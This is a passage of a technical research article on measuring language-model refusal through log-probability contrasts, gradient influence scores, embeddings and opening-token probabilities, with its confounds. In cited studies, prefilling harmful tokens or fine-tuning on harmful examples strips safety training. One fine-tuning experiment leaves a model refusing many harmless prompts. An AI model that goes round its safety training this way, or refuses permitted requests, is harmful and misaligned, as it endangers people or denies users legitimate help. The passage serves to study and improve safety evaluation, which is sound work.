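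It is not safe to assume that formatting always helps the unsafe text. In the WildJailbreak completions, the most frequent three-token sequence that Liu and colleagues found is a full stop followed by two asterisks, which mark bold text. It occurs 9,191 times, against 3,643 for "I'm sorry". Layout can also steer the choice of training examples, as with the lists and mathematics that turned up among the data selected in *What is in Your Safe Data?*

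Tone affects the score in the same way. "I'm sorry, but" and "Certainly! Here is" are both stock polite phrases, and a blunt "No." may be less likely than either. Comparing "No." with a cheerful compliant answer could therefore make a model look more willing to comply than comparing an apology with a curt compliant answer, although the choice of pair doesn't change how often the model refuses.

### Authorship

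A researcher can usually get a refusal by asking the model. The model declines to write the unsafe answer, so that answer often comes from a person or another model. The score then compares the model's own text with text from another source.

The average cost of importing text has an exact form. Write $p$ for the scored model and $q$ for the author of the text. The expected summed log-probability is

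$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log p(y)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the author's text would be to someone who knew the author's habits perfectly. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise from scoring the text with $p$ instead of $q$. It is zero when the model scores its own samples and positive otherwise. Imported text therefore scores lower on average unless its author writes more predictably than the model does. A stock refusal from another model could well be an exception.

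Measuring the effect of authorship directly requires at least two models, each scoring both models' texts, because one model's texts might be easier to predict. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, made this comparison with answers to maths, coding and commonsense questions in which GPT-4 had corrected mistakes with as few changes as possible.

| Scoring model | Perplexity of Mistral's answers | Perplexity of Llama 2's answers |
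|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.47 | 3.51 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.32 | 2.75 |

Each model found its own answers more predictable. Averaging the two differences removes any general advantage of one set of answers and leaves a gap of about 0.27 in log-probability per token. If a gap of that size carried over to a 300-token phishing email, using an email written by another model would lower the summed log-probability by about 81. The models are old and the answers are not refusals, so this figure is only a rough guide. *SOL* (2026) reports the same pattern in a different setting, where GPT-2 Large scores its own text better than text from the more capable GPT-2 XL.

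Text by one AI system can also be easier for a different one to predict than text by a person, even when the content is much the same. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite people's personal narratives and scored the results with GPT-2. The size of the effect varied a great deal between systems. Perplexity fell from 22.8 for the originals to 17.7 for GPT-5.4's versions, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

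Perplexity varies more among individual texts than between the human and machine averages. In 200 samples scored with GPT-2, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found an average perplexity of 40.0 for human text and 30.2 for machine text, with standard deviations of 19.3 and 12.2. Wording also changes the score when the author stays the same. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers to maths problems and sorted the versions by Mistral's perplexity. The lower group averaged 2.20 and the higher 5.58. Sorting guarantees some gap, but its size shows how much a paraphrase can change the score.

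Text from a model's training data can score like text the model generated. Bodin and colleagues tested scores meant to detect whether a model was trained on a given response. Several of these scores use the response's likelihood. For Tülu-3-8B, whose training data are public, the scores mostly agreed and favoured examples from those data. A refusal copied from a public safety dataset may therefore score higher than a newly written one if the model was trained on that dataset.

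One way to avoid the mismatch is to use only text that the model wrote. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *DRIFT* when looking for training examples that would improve a model on maths, coding, reasoning and knowledge questions. Influence scores usually use a reference answer from an outside source as the target text. DRIFT instead samples the model's own answers and gives correct ones a weight of +1 and incorrect ones −1, so the same model wrote both sides of the contrast.

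The choice of author affects gradients in a way that follows from the rules of probability. Averaged over everything the model might write after a prompt, the gradient of the log-probability is zero:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The gradients that raise the log-probability of each answer cancel on average when the answers are sampled from the model itself. They generally do not cancel when the answers come from an outside author, and the remainder points partly towards writing like that author. Wang and colleagues measured the norm of the combined target gradient, before any weighting for correctness, in two 7-billion-parameter models. For Olmo3 it was 5.495 with outside answers and 0.123 with the model's own. For OpenR1-Distill it was 0.337 and 0.007. Some of the reduction may come from averaging more texts,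 since they sampled 32 answers per question from Olmo3 and 8 from OpenR1-Distill. But even with independent noise, averaging 32 samples would reduce the norm only about 5.7-fold, compared with the 45-fold difference for Olmo3.

A smaller gradient may not be more useful, so they also trained each model further on the highest-scoring 10% of its training examples. Replacing one outside answer per question with one correct answer from the model itself raised the average benchmark score from 38.66 to 39.35 for Olmo3, and from 57.66 to 57.87 for OpenR1-Distill. Using more of the model's answers, with negative weights for the incorrect ones, raised the scores to 40.12 and 58.66. When the incorrect answers had positive weights instead, the scores were only 38.86 and 57.75. Most of the gain for OpenR1-Distill, and about half of it for Olmo3, therefore came from using more answers and contrasting the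 correct ones with the incorrect ones.

DRIFT also corrects for gradient size, and its results add to the doubts about cosine similarity. Cosine similarity divides by the gradient norm, which removes the norm's effect only if influence scores grow in proportion to it, with an exponent of 1. With the model's own answers as targets, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.92 to 2.30. One faulty training example, with a long prompt and the response "[To be determined following the aforementioned steps]", ranked in the top 0.004% without correction, the top 1.7% with cosine similarity, and only the top 25% after dividing by the norm raised to the fitted exponent.

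Applying this approach to refusal is harder, because if a model complies with one harmful request in a thousand, getting a single unsafe answer would take about a thousand samples. A researcher could get one sooner with a prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training, but an answer that is typical after that prompt could still be untypical after the plain one. If the only unsafe answers available come from an outside author, taking the refusal from the same author makes the comparison fairer, although a stock refusal will probably still be closer to the model's own writing than a long answer.

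### What averaging removes

Averaging over many pairs tends to cancel differences that favour the safe text in some pairs and the unsafe text in others, such as a rare surname in an email or an odd synonym in a refusal. If these differences give individual mean contrasts a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.05 with 100 independent pairs and 0.005 with 10,000.

A difference that runs in the same direction in every pair does not shrink as pairs are added. Suppose a model leans slightly towards complying, which contributes −0.1 to the mean contrast, and taking every unsafe answer from another source adds 0.27. The mean settles at 0.17, which has the wrong sign, and more pairs only make that sign look more certain. Gradients have the same problem. If every pair uses the same refusal, the details of the different answers average out while the refusal's contribution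 remains, so a larger sample can make the result more specific to that refusal.

Whether a property averages out depends on how the researcher assigns it. Lists cause little lasting bias if they are equally common in safe and unsafe texts, but a large bias if only the unsafe texts use them. Collecting unsafe answers from many people averages out each person's habits, but not the effect of having people, rather than the model, write them. Varying the refusals also helps only partly. In Kim and Kim's experiment, using 15 different wordings undid half of the stock refusal's effect on one set of harmless questions and about three quarters on another. Every version still opened with a refusal, so changing the wording could not average out that shared feature.

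## How subject matter is mistaken for the decision to refuse

A refusal and a phishing email with the same length, layout and author still differ in subject matter, because only the email contains a fake invoice and a link to a fake login page. This difference can also cause a log-probability contrast.

### Four properties that usually occur together

Four properties can affect the difference in log-probability between safe and unsafe completions: a harmful topic in the prompt, harmful content in the completion, the model's judgement that the request is harmful, and the act of refusing. Harmful content is text that would help someone do harm, so a warning about phishing has a harmful topic but no harmful content. Researchers can only infer the model's judgement from its replies or activations.

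In most safety data, harmful requests get refusals and harmless ones get answers. A score that tracks only the topic then looks just like one that tracks refusal. Less common cases separate them:

| Case | Harmful topic in prompt | Harmful content in completion | Model judges request harmful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, stock refusal | yes | no | probably | yes |
| Harmless request, answer | no | no | probably not | no |
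| Harmless request, refusal | no | no | unclear | yes |
| Harmful request, answer | yes | yes | unclear | no |
| Harmful request, refusal that names the topic | yes | no, but shares its words | probably | yes |

A score that measures refusal should be high for a refusal to answer a question about yoga and low for a phishing email, whereas a score that measures topic would reverse that order. "I can't help you write a phishing email" should score like any other refusal, but a score that depends on vocabulary will place it closer to the email.

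*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) added a "refusal direction" to a model's activations while it processed 100 harmless instructions. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". So a model can refuse without any harmful topic in the prompt. It is less clear whether the added direction made the model judge yoga to be harmful, since a model that has begun to refuse may just continue with a stock reason.

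The same study scored refusal and harm separately. It counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to check for harmful content. The two scores can conflict because a reply can apologise and then comply, and an incoherent reply can be harmless without being a refusal.

Scoring both completions after the same prompt keeps the prompt's topic constant, but the topic's effect cancels only if it changes both scores equally. Suppose the unsafe completion is a phishing email, and naming phishing in the prompt raises the log-probability of 20 of its words, such as "invoice" and "password", by 2 each and leaves the refusal's score unchanged. The refusal's total log-probability minus the email's then falls by 40, although the model may be no more willing to comply.

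Comparing safe and unsafe completions of the same prompt also confounds harmful content with refusal, because only the unsafe completion contains harmful content and only the safe one refuses. Separating the two requires a crossed design that includes, for example, completions that agree to help but give only harmless advice.

### Words that reveal the topic

A topic can easily end up with the label "refusal". The main results of *Beyond Attack Success Rate* rely on handwritten lists of refusing words, such as "sorry", and complying words, such as "sure". As a check, the study also derived lists from model responses. It put the harmful replies from successful attacks in a compliant group. In the refusal group it put the replies from failed attacks, together with replies to harmless requests. For every word $w$ that occurred at least five times, it then computed

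$$\log P(w \mid \text{compliant}) - \log P(w \mid \text{refusal})$$

and built the lists from the words with the most extreme values.

The refusal list included "cannot" and "harmful", but also "energy", "sleep", "ingredients", "cooking" and "solar". The compliance list included "phishing", "rootkit", "deepfake" and "scam". Words like "cooking" have nothing to do with refusing and most likely came from the harmless requests, which the model had no reason to refuse.

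The derived lists nevertheless predicted the outcome of attacks extremely well. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a score correctly orders two randomly chosen examples, one from each group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Counting the derived words in 2,040 responses gave an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.674 for the handwritten words. Yet the derived lists would count a pancake recipe as a refusal. They would also count "I can't help with a phishing scam" as compliance, because it contains two words from the compliance list and none of the refusal words quoted above.

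The lists also transferred poorly, with an AUC of about 0.93 on the attack or model that supplied the words and about 0.65 on others. The compliance lists for different attacks shared almost no words. A marker of refusal itself should transfer better, since models often refuse very different requests in similar words. Leaving harmless requests out of the refusal group would probably remove "cooking" from the refusal list, but "phishing" would stay on the compliance list if most refusals avoid naming the topic.

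Gradient methods that search for unsafe training data also depend heavily on particular words. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* divides the tokens in an unsafe text into critical tokens, which make it unsafe, and neutral tokens, such as stop words and harmless facts. The neutral tokens add noise to the text's gradient or activations, so the method tries to remove their effect.

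An earlier version of the paper measured how useful individual words are for finding unsafe responses. It fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on data that included some unsafe responses, then tried to find them using the gradient of one word at a time. It measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the others.

| Gradient used for the search | Area under the curve |
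|---|---|
| "commit" | 0.274 |
| "poison" | 0.176 |
| "weapon" | 0.133 |
| "the" | 0.070 |
| "on" | 0.050 |
| "and" | 0.040 |
| Whole response | 0.354 |

The paper's explanation is that training on unsafe data greatly changes how the model predicts unsafe words but hardly changes how it predicts "and". But none of these words alone did as well as the whole response, so common words seem to weaken the signal without eliminating it. On a different dataset, adding more of the best tokens to the search first improved the results, then worsened them. Those tokens were chosen by how well they found examples already known to be unsafe, so the test illustrates the problem but is not a practical way to choose tokens.

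The method in the earlier version replaced the model's response with training texts that an external classifier had flagged as unsafe. This raised the area under the curve from 0.354 to 0.741. The top 100 examples then included 57 of the 66 unsafe ones, up from 19.

Other work points to similar problems with whole-text scores. *IF-GUIDE*, by Coalson, Bae and colleagues, found that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding harmful training records and developed a version that scores individual tokens. *Concept Influence* found that ordinary influence functions picked out clusters of training text about legal frameworks or tax terms simply because those words appeared.

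Focusing on words like "poison" makes sense in a search for unsafe text, because that vocabulary is part of what the researcher is looking for. A search for refusal needs different words. A filter that keeps only words like "poison" would discard all of "I can't help with that", because every word in it is common. It would reduce "I can't help you poison your neighbour" to "poison", the one word that the refusal is likely to share with a harmful answer.

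Gradient comparisons can give more weight to topic words than to refusal words even without a filter. The inner product of two examples' last-layer gradients includes the factor $(e_y-p)\cdot(e_{y'}-p')$. If both examples continue with "poison" and the model gave it a probability of 5% each time, this factor is at least 0.90. If both continue with the next word of a stock refusal and the model gave that word 95% each time, the factor is at most 0.005. When the internal states are equally similar in both cases, the shared topic word therefore contributes at least 180 times as much to the inner product as the shared refusal word.

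Earlier layers complicate this calculation, but a training example that refuses to discuss poison could still get a high influence score for a completion that explains how to use it. A developer who deletes the highest-scoring examples to make a model safer might then delete some examples of refusals.

The words that matter in a search for unsafe text may not sound dangerous. The earlier version of the denoised-representation paper also looked for 150 biographies of female physicians that it had deliberately relabelled "nurse". The word is harmless in itself, and the bias is in applying it to a female physician's biography. Similarly, "I can't help with that" is an appropriate response to a request for a phishing email but a mistake in response to a question about yoga.

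### Safe responses are not the same as refusals

Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, can be used to measure how much the prompt's topic contributes. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) tested a simple safety score based on them. The score is the cosine similarity between a new response's embedding and the "safe prototype", which is the average embedding of responses known to be safe. An earlier detector of hidden harmful behaviour in models used this score, but its harmful and safe responses were on different topics, which made them easier to tell apart.

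Kadadekar used three datasets and four embedding models. In two of the datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, people had labelled the responses as safe or unsafe. Kadadekar kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, which left 1,868 responses for testing. From PKU-SafeRLHF, Kadadekar kept pairs with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt, which left 1,743 pairs for testing. A jury of language models labelled the 948 test responses from the third dataset, Aegis 2.0, where safe and unsafe responses were not matched by prompt.

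The AUCs below show how well each score ranked safe responses above unsafe ones. Ranges cover the four embedding models.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Response length alone | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |

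On PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis, a response's length predicted its safety better than its similarity to the safe prototype did. On BeaverTails, both were about equally poor predictors. Similarity to the prototype did worst on Aegis, where unsafe responses usually had higher similarity scores than safe ones.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses, with each individual embedding scaled to length 1. The average prototype score of safe responses exceeds that of unsafe ones by

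$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2 - \mu_u\cdot\mu_s}{\lVert\mu_s\rVert}.$$

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one for topic and one for safety, and the averages are $\mu_s=(0.8,\,0.1)$ for safe responses and $\mu_u=(0.9,\,-0.1)$ for unsafe ones. Then $\Delta$ is about −0.07, so unsafe responses score higher on average despite their lower safety value, because they are more typical of the topic both groups share. In the actual data, the two averages had cosine similarities between 0.825 and 0.999.

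Subtracting the unsafe average gives the direction $(-0.1,\,0.2)$. Safe responses score higher on average along this direction, but a fifth of its squared length still comes from topic, so subtraction doesn't remove every difference in subject matter.

The effect of topic can be large. On the full datasets, a score computed from the prompts alone predicted whether the responses were safe with an AUC of 0.679–0.731 for BeaverTails and 0.741–0.831 for PKU-SafeRLHF. A method could therefore seem good at judging responses when it had mostly learned which prompts tend to get unsafe ones. After Kadadekar restricted the data to matched prompts, the AUC fell to 0.522–0.548 for BeaverTails and to exactly 0.500 for PKU-SafeRLHF, where both responses in a pair have the same prompt and so must get the same score. On Aegis, without matching, the prompts alone gave an AUC of 0.621–0.649, so part of the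 high AUC for the difference of averages on that dataset may come from the prompts.

Stock refusals had little effect on any of these results. At most 5.1% of the safe responses in any dataset opened with a standard refusal phrase, and removing these responses changed no AUC for the prototype or the difference of averages by more than 0.015. Some of the remaining safe responses may have declined in other words, but it would probably be a mistake to call the difference between safe and unsafe averages a refusal direction.

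The study is about embeddings, which represent what a response is about. Its figures are therefore not direct evidence about log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to write a response. But the formula for $\Delta$ holds for any vectors, including gradients. If researchers rank training examples by their inner product with the average gradient of many refusals, an unsafe example on the same topics could outrank a refusal. Using the gradient of a contrast reduces this risk, but that gradient still depends on the topic words in the unsafe completions.

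Before attributing a high-scoring set of training examples to refusal, a researcher can test how well the prompts alone predict which examples score highly. If they predict this well, the scores may reflect the topic of the prompts. The ranking would then be weak evidence of a link with refusal, although a link would still be possible, since models refuse some topics more often than others.

### When refusal explains a broader measurement

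Conversely, a score meant to measure something broader can mostly measure refusal. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied how values changed during the training of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose training data and intermediate versions are available to researchers. The model's safety-related values became stronger when it trained on example responses and weaker during direct preference optimization (DPO).

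Sun and colleagues tried to predict how OLMo's values would change during DPO from the preference pairs alone. For each pair, they took the difference between the model's activations on the chosen and rejected responses, and computed its inner product with a direction for each value. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. However, most of the change in values came from OLMo's reduced tendency to refuse, and Sun and colleagues concluded that their method was probably detecting this simpler trait. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, also found that the earlier OLMo 2 complied with harmful requests more often after DPO, though only when prompts contained a distractor. It checked the cause by editing the data and retraining.

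A longer account of the OLMo 3 work, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, explains how refusal affected the measurement. The evaluation had 43,960 queries, each of which set two of 265 values against each other. For each query, Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 sample responses that ranged from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. A language model then judged where OLMo's reply fell on these scales. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property rights, the highest-scoring sample responses were consistently refusals. A model could therefore score highly on respect for intellectual property rights just by refusing often.

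To see how widespread this was, the study calculated the share of refusals among the highest-scoring sample responses for each value. It then compared these shares with how strongly 12 leading models expressed the values. The correlation was strong for many of the models. It was positive for the Claude models, which favoured the values associated with refusal, and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

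The researchers then rebuilt the evaluation with queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse and sample responses that were not refusals. The changes in values still correlated with the original refusal shares, though less strongly. The account suggests that a general safety factor moves many values together. This factor may be a general tendency to judge requests as harmful, or a cautious style that appears even in helpful answers. The rebuilt evaluation does not distinguish between these, and because its queries are milder, it provides less evidence about how a model handles dangerous ones.

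The same account reports that training OLMo on a preference dataset called HH-Harmless made it less safe, even though the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. This happened because the chosen responses were still much less safe than those OLMo would have written. A log-probability contrast on such a pair would treat the chosen response as the safe completion, even if both responses comply with the request and the chosen one is only less harmful.

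## Measuring the tendency to refuse instead of one sample refusal

A log-probability contrast compares two texts, but refusing is a property of everything a model might write after a prompt. A model asked for a phishing email could decline with "I can't help with that", "No, that would be fraud" or a paragraph about online scams. If $R$ is the set of all completions that refuse, the probability of refusal is

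$$P(R \mid x) = \sum_{y \in R} p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A contrast compares the log-probability of one refusal with that of one compliant completion. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the time, in one of 20 equally likely wordings, and otherwise writes one of a million equally likely emails. Each refusal then has a probability of 0.5% and each email 0.00009%. The difference in summed log-probability is 8.6 nats in favour of the refusal, although the model complies 90% of the time. Sums favour short texts partly because the probability of giving a long answer is split among many more variants.

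### Wordings that compete for probability

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests. A language model assigns probability to every possible text, including texts that are not among the options. In one question, a man wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The right answer, "whirlpool bath", loses probability to "bathtub", which means much the same but is not an option. When asked for the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

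Their correction compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short, neutral text from the same domain:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

Domain-conditional pointwise mutual information divides a completion's probability after the prompt by its probability after a neutral text. If the prompt is "The bar closed because", the neutral text is just "because". A rare wording has a low probability after both, so its rarity cancels.

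With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, to 58.0%, from 33.2% with summed log-probabilities and 43.8% with averaged ones. But on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, the correction did worse than both, with 53.5% accuracy compared with 57.6% for the sum and 77.2% for the average.

In a hypothetical example of the correction applied to refusals, the neutral text is an empty conversation in which the model speaks first.

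| Completion | Probability after a request for a phishing email | Probability after the neutral text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 30% | 0.03% | 1,000 |
| "That isn't something I'll write." | 0.03% | 0.00003% | 1,000 |
| "Subject: Verify your account" | 0.3% | 0.0001% | 3,000 |

Without the correction, the email's subject line scores higher than the second refusal but lower than the first, so the result depends on which refusal the researcher chose. The correction gives both refusals the same score. But it puts the subject line above both, because the request makes phishing vocabulary much more likely, even though the model will seldom write the email. The corrected score measures how much a prompt raises a text's probability, and a text can still be unlikely after a large increase.

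Another approach is to list the options in the prompt, which moves probability onto them. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this does not always make the model's choices more accurate. A researcher could ask a chat model to reply only "refuse" or "comply". Nearly all the probability might then fall on those two words, but their probabilities would measure the model's stated choice, which may differ from its actual behavior.

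### When both completions lose probability

Texts outside the pair also matter when training changes the contrast. DPO can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected completions while making both less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen completion's probability. The lost probability moves to other texts, which can mean the opposite of the chosen completion.

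They first showed this with one-word answers, training each model on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

The last-layer matrix $W$, which has one row for each token, helps explain why training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can raise the score of "Yes". The training moves the internal state in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which raises the score of every token whose row points the same way. Suppose each row has two numbers, the first of which runs from denial to agreement. "Yes" is $(1, 1)$, "No" is $(-1, 1)$ and "Never" is $(-1.5, 1)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(0.5, 0)$, which points towards agreement and so raises the score of "Yes".

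If "No" starts at 85%, "Yes" at 10% and "Never" at 5%, a small step in this direction, with $W$ held fixed, changes their log-probabilities in the proportions −0.09, +0.91 and −0.34. The step makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also lowers the probability of both and raises that of "Yes".

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal, they sampled two responses from the model, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better than answers, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

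For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs resembled "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of answers. A pair with one refusal and one answer is less likely to cause displacement, so the risk for an ordinary safe–unsafe contrast is probably lower than these results suggest. The results are more worrying for training on pairs that a researcher has made as alike as possible to remove other differences.

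To find the responsible pairs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. Let $h^+_k$ be the state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen completion, and $h^-_k$ the same for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \Big(\sum_k h^+_k\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_k h^-_k\Big) - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^+_k \Big\rVert^2.$$

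The score is high when the rejected completion's hidden states point in the same direction as the chosen one's and their sum is at least as large. In tests on general preference data, which used sets of 512 pairs from five levels of this score, the log-probability of the chosen completions fell further when models trained on higher-scoring pairs. Neither the edit distance between the two completions nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the drop.

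Length affects this score too. Nearly all the inner products between states are positive, so a long rejected completion raises the score just by adding terms. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version to filter the refusal data. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an ordinary training loss on the chosen completions also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

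Later studies treat displacement as a general problem with DPO. *ACPO* (2026) found it in models that handle both images and text, where the chosen response's score rose briefly and then fell markedly after step 1,000. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes how probability can concentrate on outputs that were already likely while both responses in the pair become less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for loss functions that avoid the problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses, though they measure similarity differently.

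Because of displacement, an influence score can accurately measure the change in the gap between two completions but be wrong about whether the model becomes more likely to refuse. A training example may widen the gap between "I can't help with that" and one particular email while making a different email more likely. Tracking the two log-probabilities separately would show whether both are falling, but only the model's actual replies show which completions became more likely instead.

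### Opening tokens

Many chat models show within a few words whether they will refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested two of them on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers also tested the corresponding base models, which have had no safety training. Without a prefix, these gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions for Llama and 85.4% for Gemma. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models can therefore continue a refusal well, and safety training may only have to teach them to start one. Starting with only "I apologize" was less effective, leaving about 14% of replies harmful in both models.

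Qi and colleagues computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between chat and base models at each token of a harmful answer to see where safety training had changed the predictions. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. When they started the chat models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose quickly with the number of tokens supplied, from near zero to over 50%.

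Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples produced by far the largest losses and gradients on the first few tokens. Six gradient steps raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Two later analyses try to explain why safety training acts mostly on the first tokens of a reply. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that early tokens get stronger gradients because they influence all the tokens after them. On Llama-3.1-8B, they found a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of a reply and about 0.5 some 20 tokens later. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change early positions and leave later predictions close to the base model's. Both accounts are consistent with the factor $1-p$ in the gradient,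 since a base model that already continues "I cannot" with a refusal has little left to learn after those words.

This is good evidence for scoring only the opening tokens, as *What is in Your Safe Data?* does with its ten-token gradients. Such a score also isn't diluted by averaging over a long answer. But it depends on which openings the researcher picks, and not everything that changes at the start of a reply is refusal. Bach and colleagues looked for tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. The most common were line breaks, punctuation and the end-of-text marker, so the divergence at the start may partly reflect the layout and manner of a chat reply.

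An opening-token score also fails when later tokens determine whether the model refuses. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. This made its predictions differ from the base model's further into harmful text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result from changing the order of training. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly the model suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the changed order.

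*ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the request before answering. The difference between the model's safety-trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment and peaked near the token where the model states its decision. The first few tokens of such a reply are weak evidence of whether it will end in a refusal.

Signs of a late refusal may not be visible in ordinary tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tried to detect harmful content from a model's internal states at different points in an answer. Detection got easier later in the answer, but it worked far better when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally open the model's turn than when they used the answer's own tokens.

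### A fixed phrase

A simpler score is the probability that a reply opens with one stock phrase. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used $\log p(\text{“I can't”} \mid x)$ to measure refusal when tracing the behaviour of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to training examples. The score adds the probabilities of two versions of the phrase with different apostrophe characters. It takes one pass through the model and has a gradient, so it is easy to use in an influence calculation.

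To check the score, the researchers generated the model's replies to 11,000 prompts and labelled them. The model refused 3,516 times, and the phrase accounted for about 88% of these refusals. But on a balanced sample, the score separated refused from answered prompts with an AUC of only 0.764. This means that if you pair a refused prompt with an answered one at random, the score ranks them in the wrong order almost a quarter of the time.

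Unusual wordings alone can't explain this. If the score had ranked 88% of refused prompts above every answered prompt, the AUROC would have been at least 0.88, however badly it ranked the rest. So it probably ranked many refusals that contain the phrase below some answered prompts, possibly because "I can't" often comes after an apology or other introduction, where a score for the start of the reply would miss it.

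The phrase had a mean probability of 63.1% over harmful prompts, close to the model's 62.7% refusal rate on harmful prompts in the full collection. A score can therefore give the right overall refusal rate and still be a poor guide to which prompts the model refuses. These figures are also hard to reconcile with the study's remark that the phrase has a low log-probability even for prompts that the model refuses.

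Training can make the score still less reliable. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 refusals and 100 harmless answers, and they put "I can't provide this." at the start of every refusal to match their score. They then measured the results in two ways:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful prompts, by phrase probability | 63.1% | 98.3% |
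| Refusal of harmful prompts, by judge | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| Correct behaviour on all prompts, by phrase probability | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| Correct behaviour on all prompts, by judge | 85.0% | 79.5% |

Fine-tuning improved the model according to the phrase score but made it worse according to the judge, a language model that read up to 30 tokens of each reply. The judge's result was worse because the gain on harmful prompts was smaller and the model now refused many harmless ones. The judge scored replies to only 200 of the 5,000 prompts, so part of the disagreement could be chance. But the original model probably also refused in words that the phrase score missed, and fine-tuning replaced some of those words with the phrase.

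### Sets of tokens

Instead of one phrase, a researcher can add up the probabilities of many words. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, chose a set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens typical of refusing and a set $\mathcal{C}$ typical of complying. If $z_v$ is the score that the last layer gives to token $v$ before the scores become probabilities, their refusal evidence score is

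$$\text{RES} = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c}.$$

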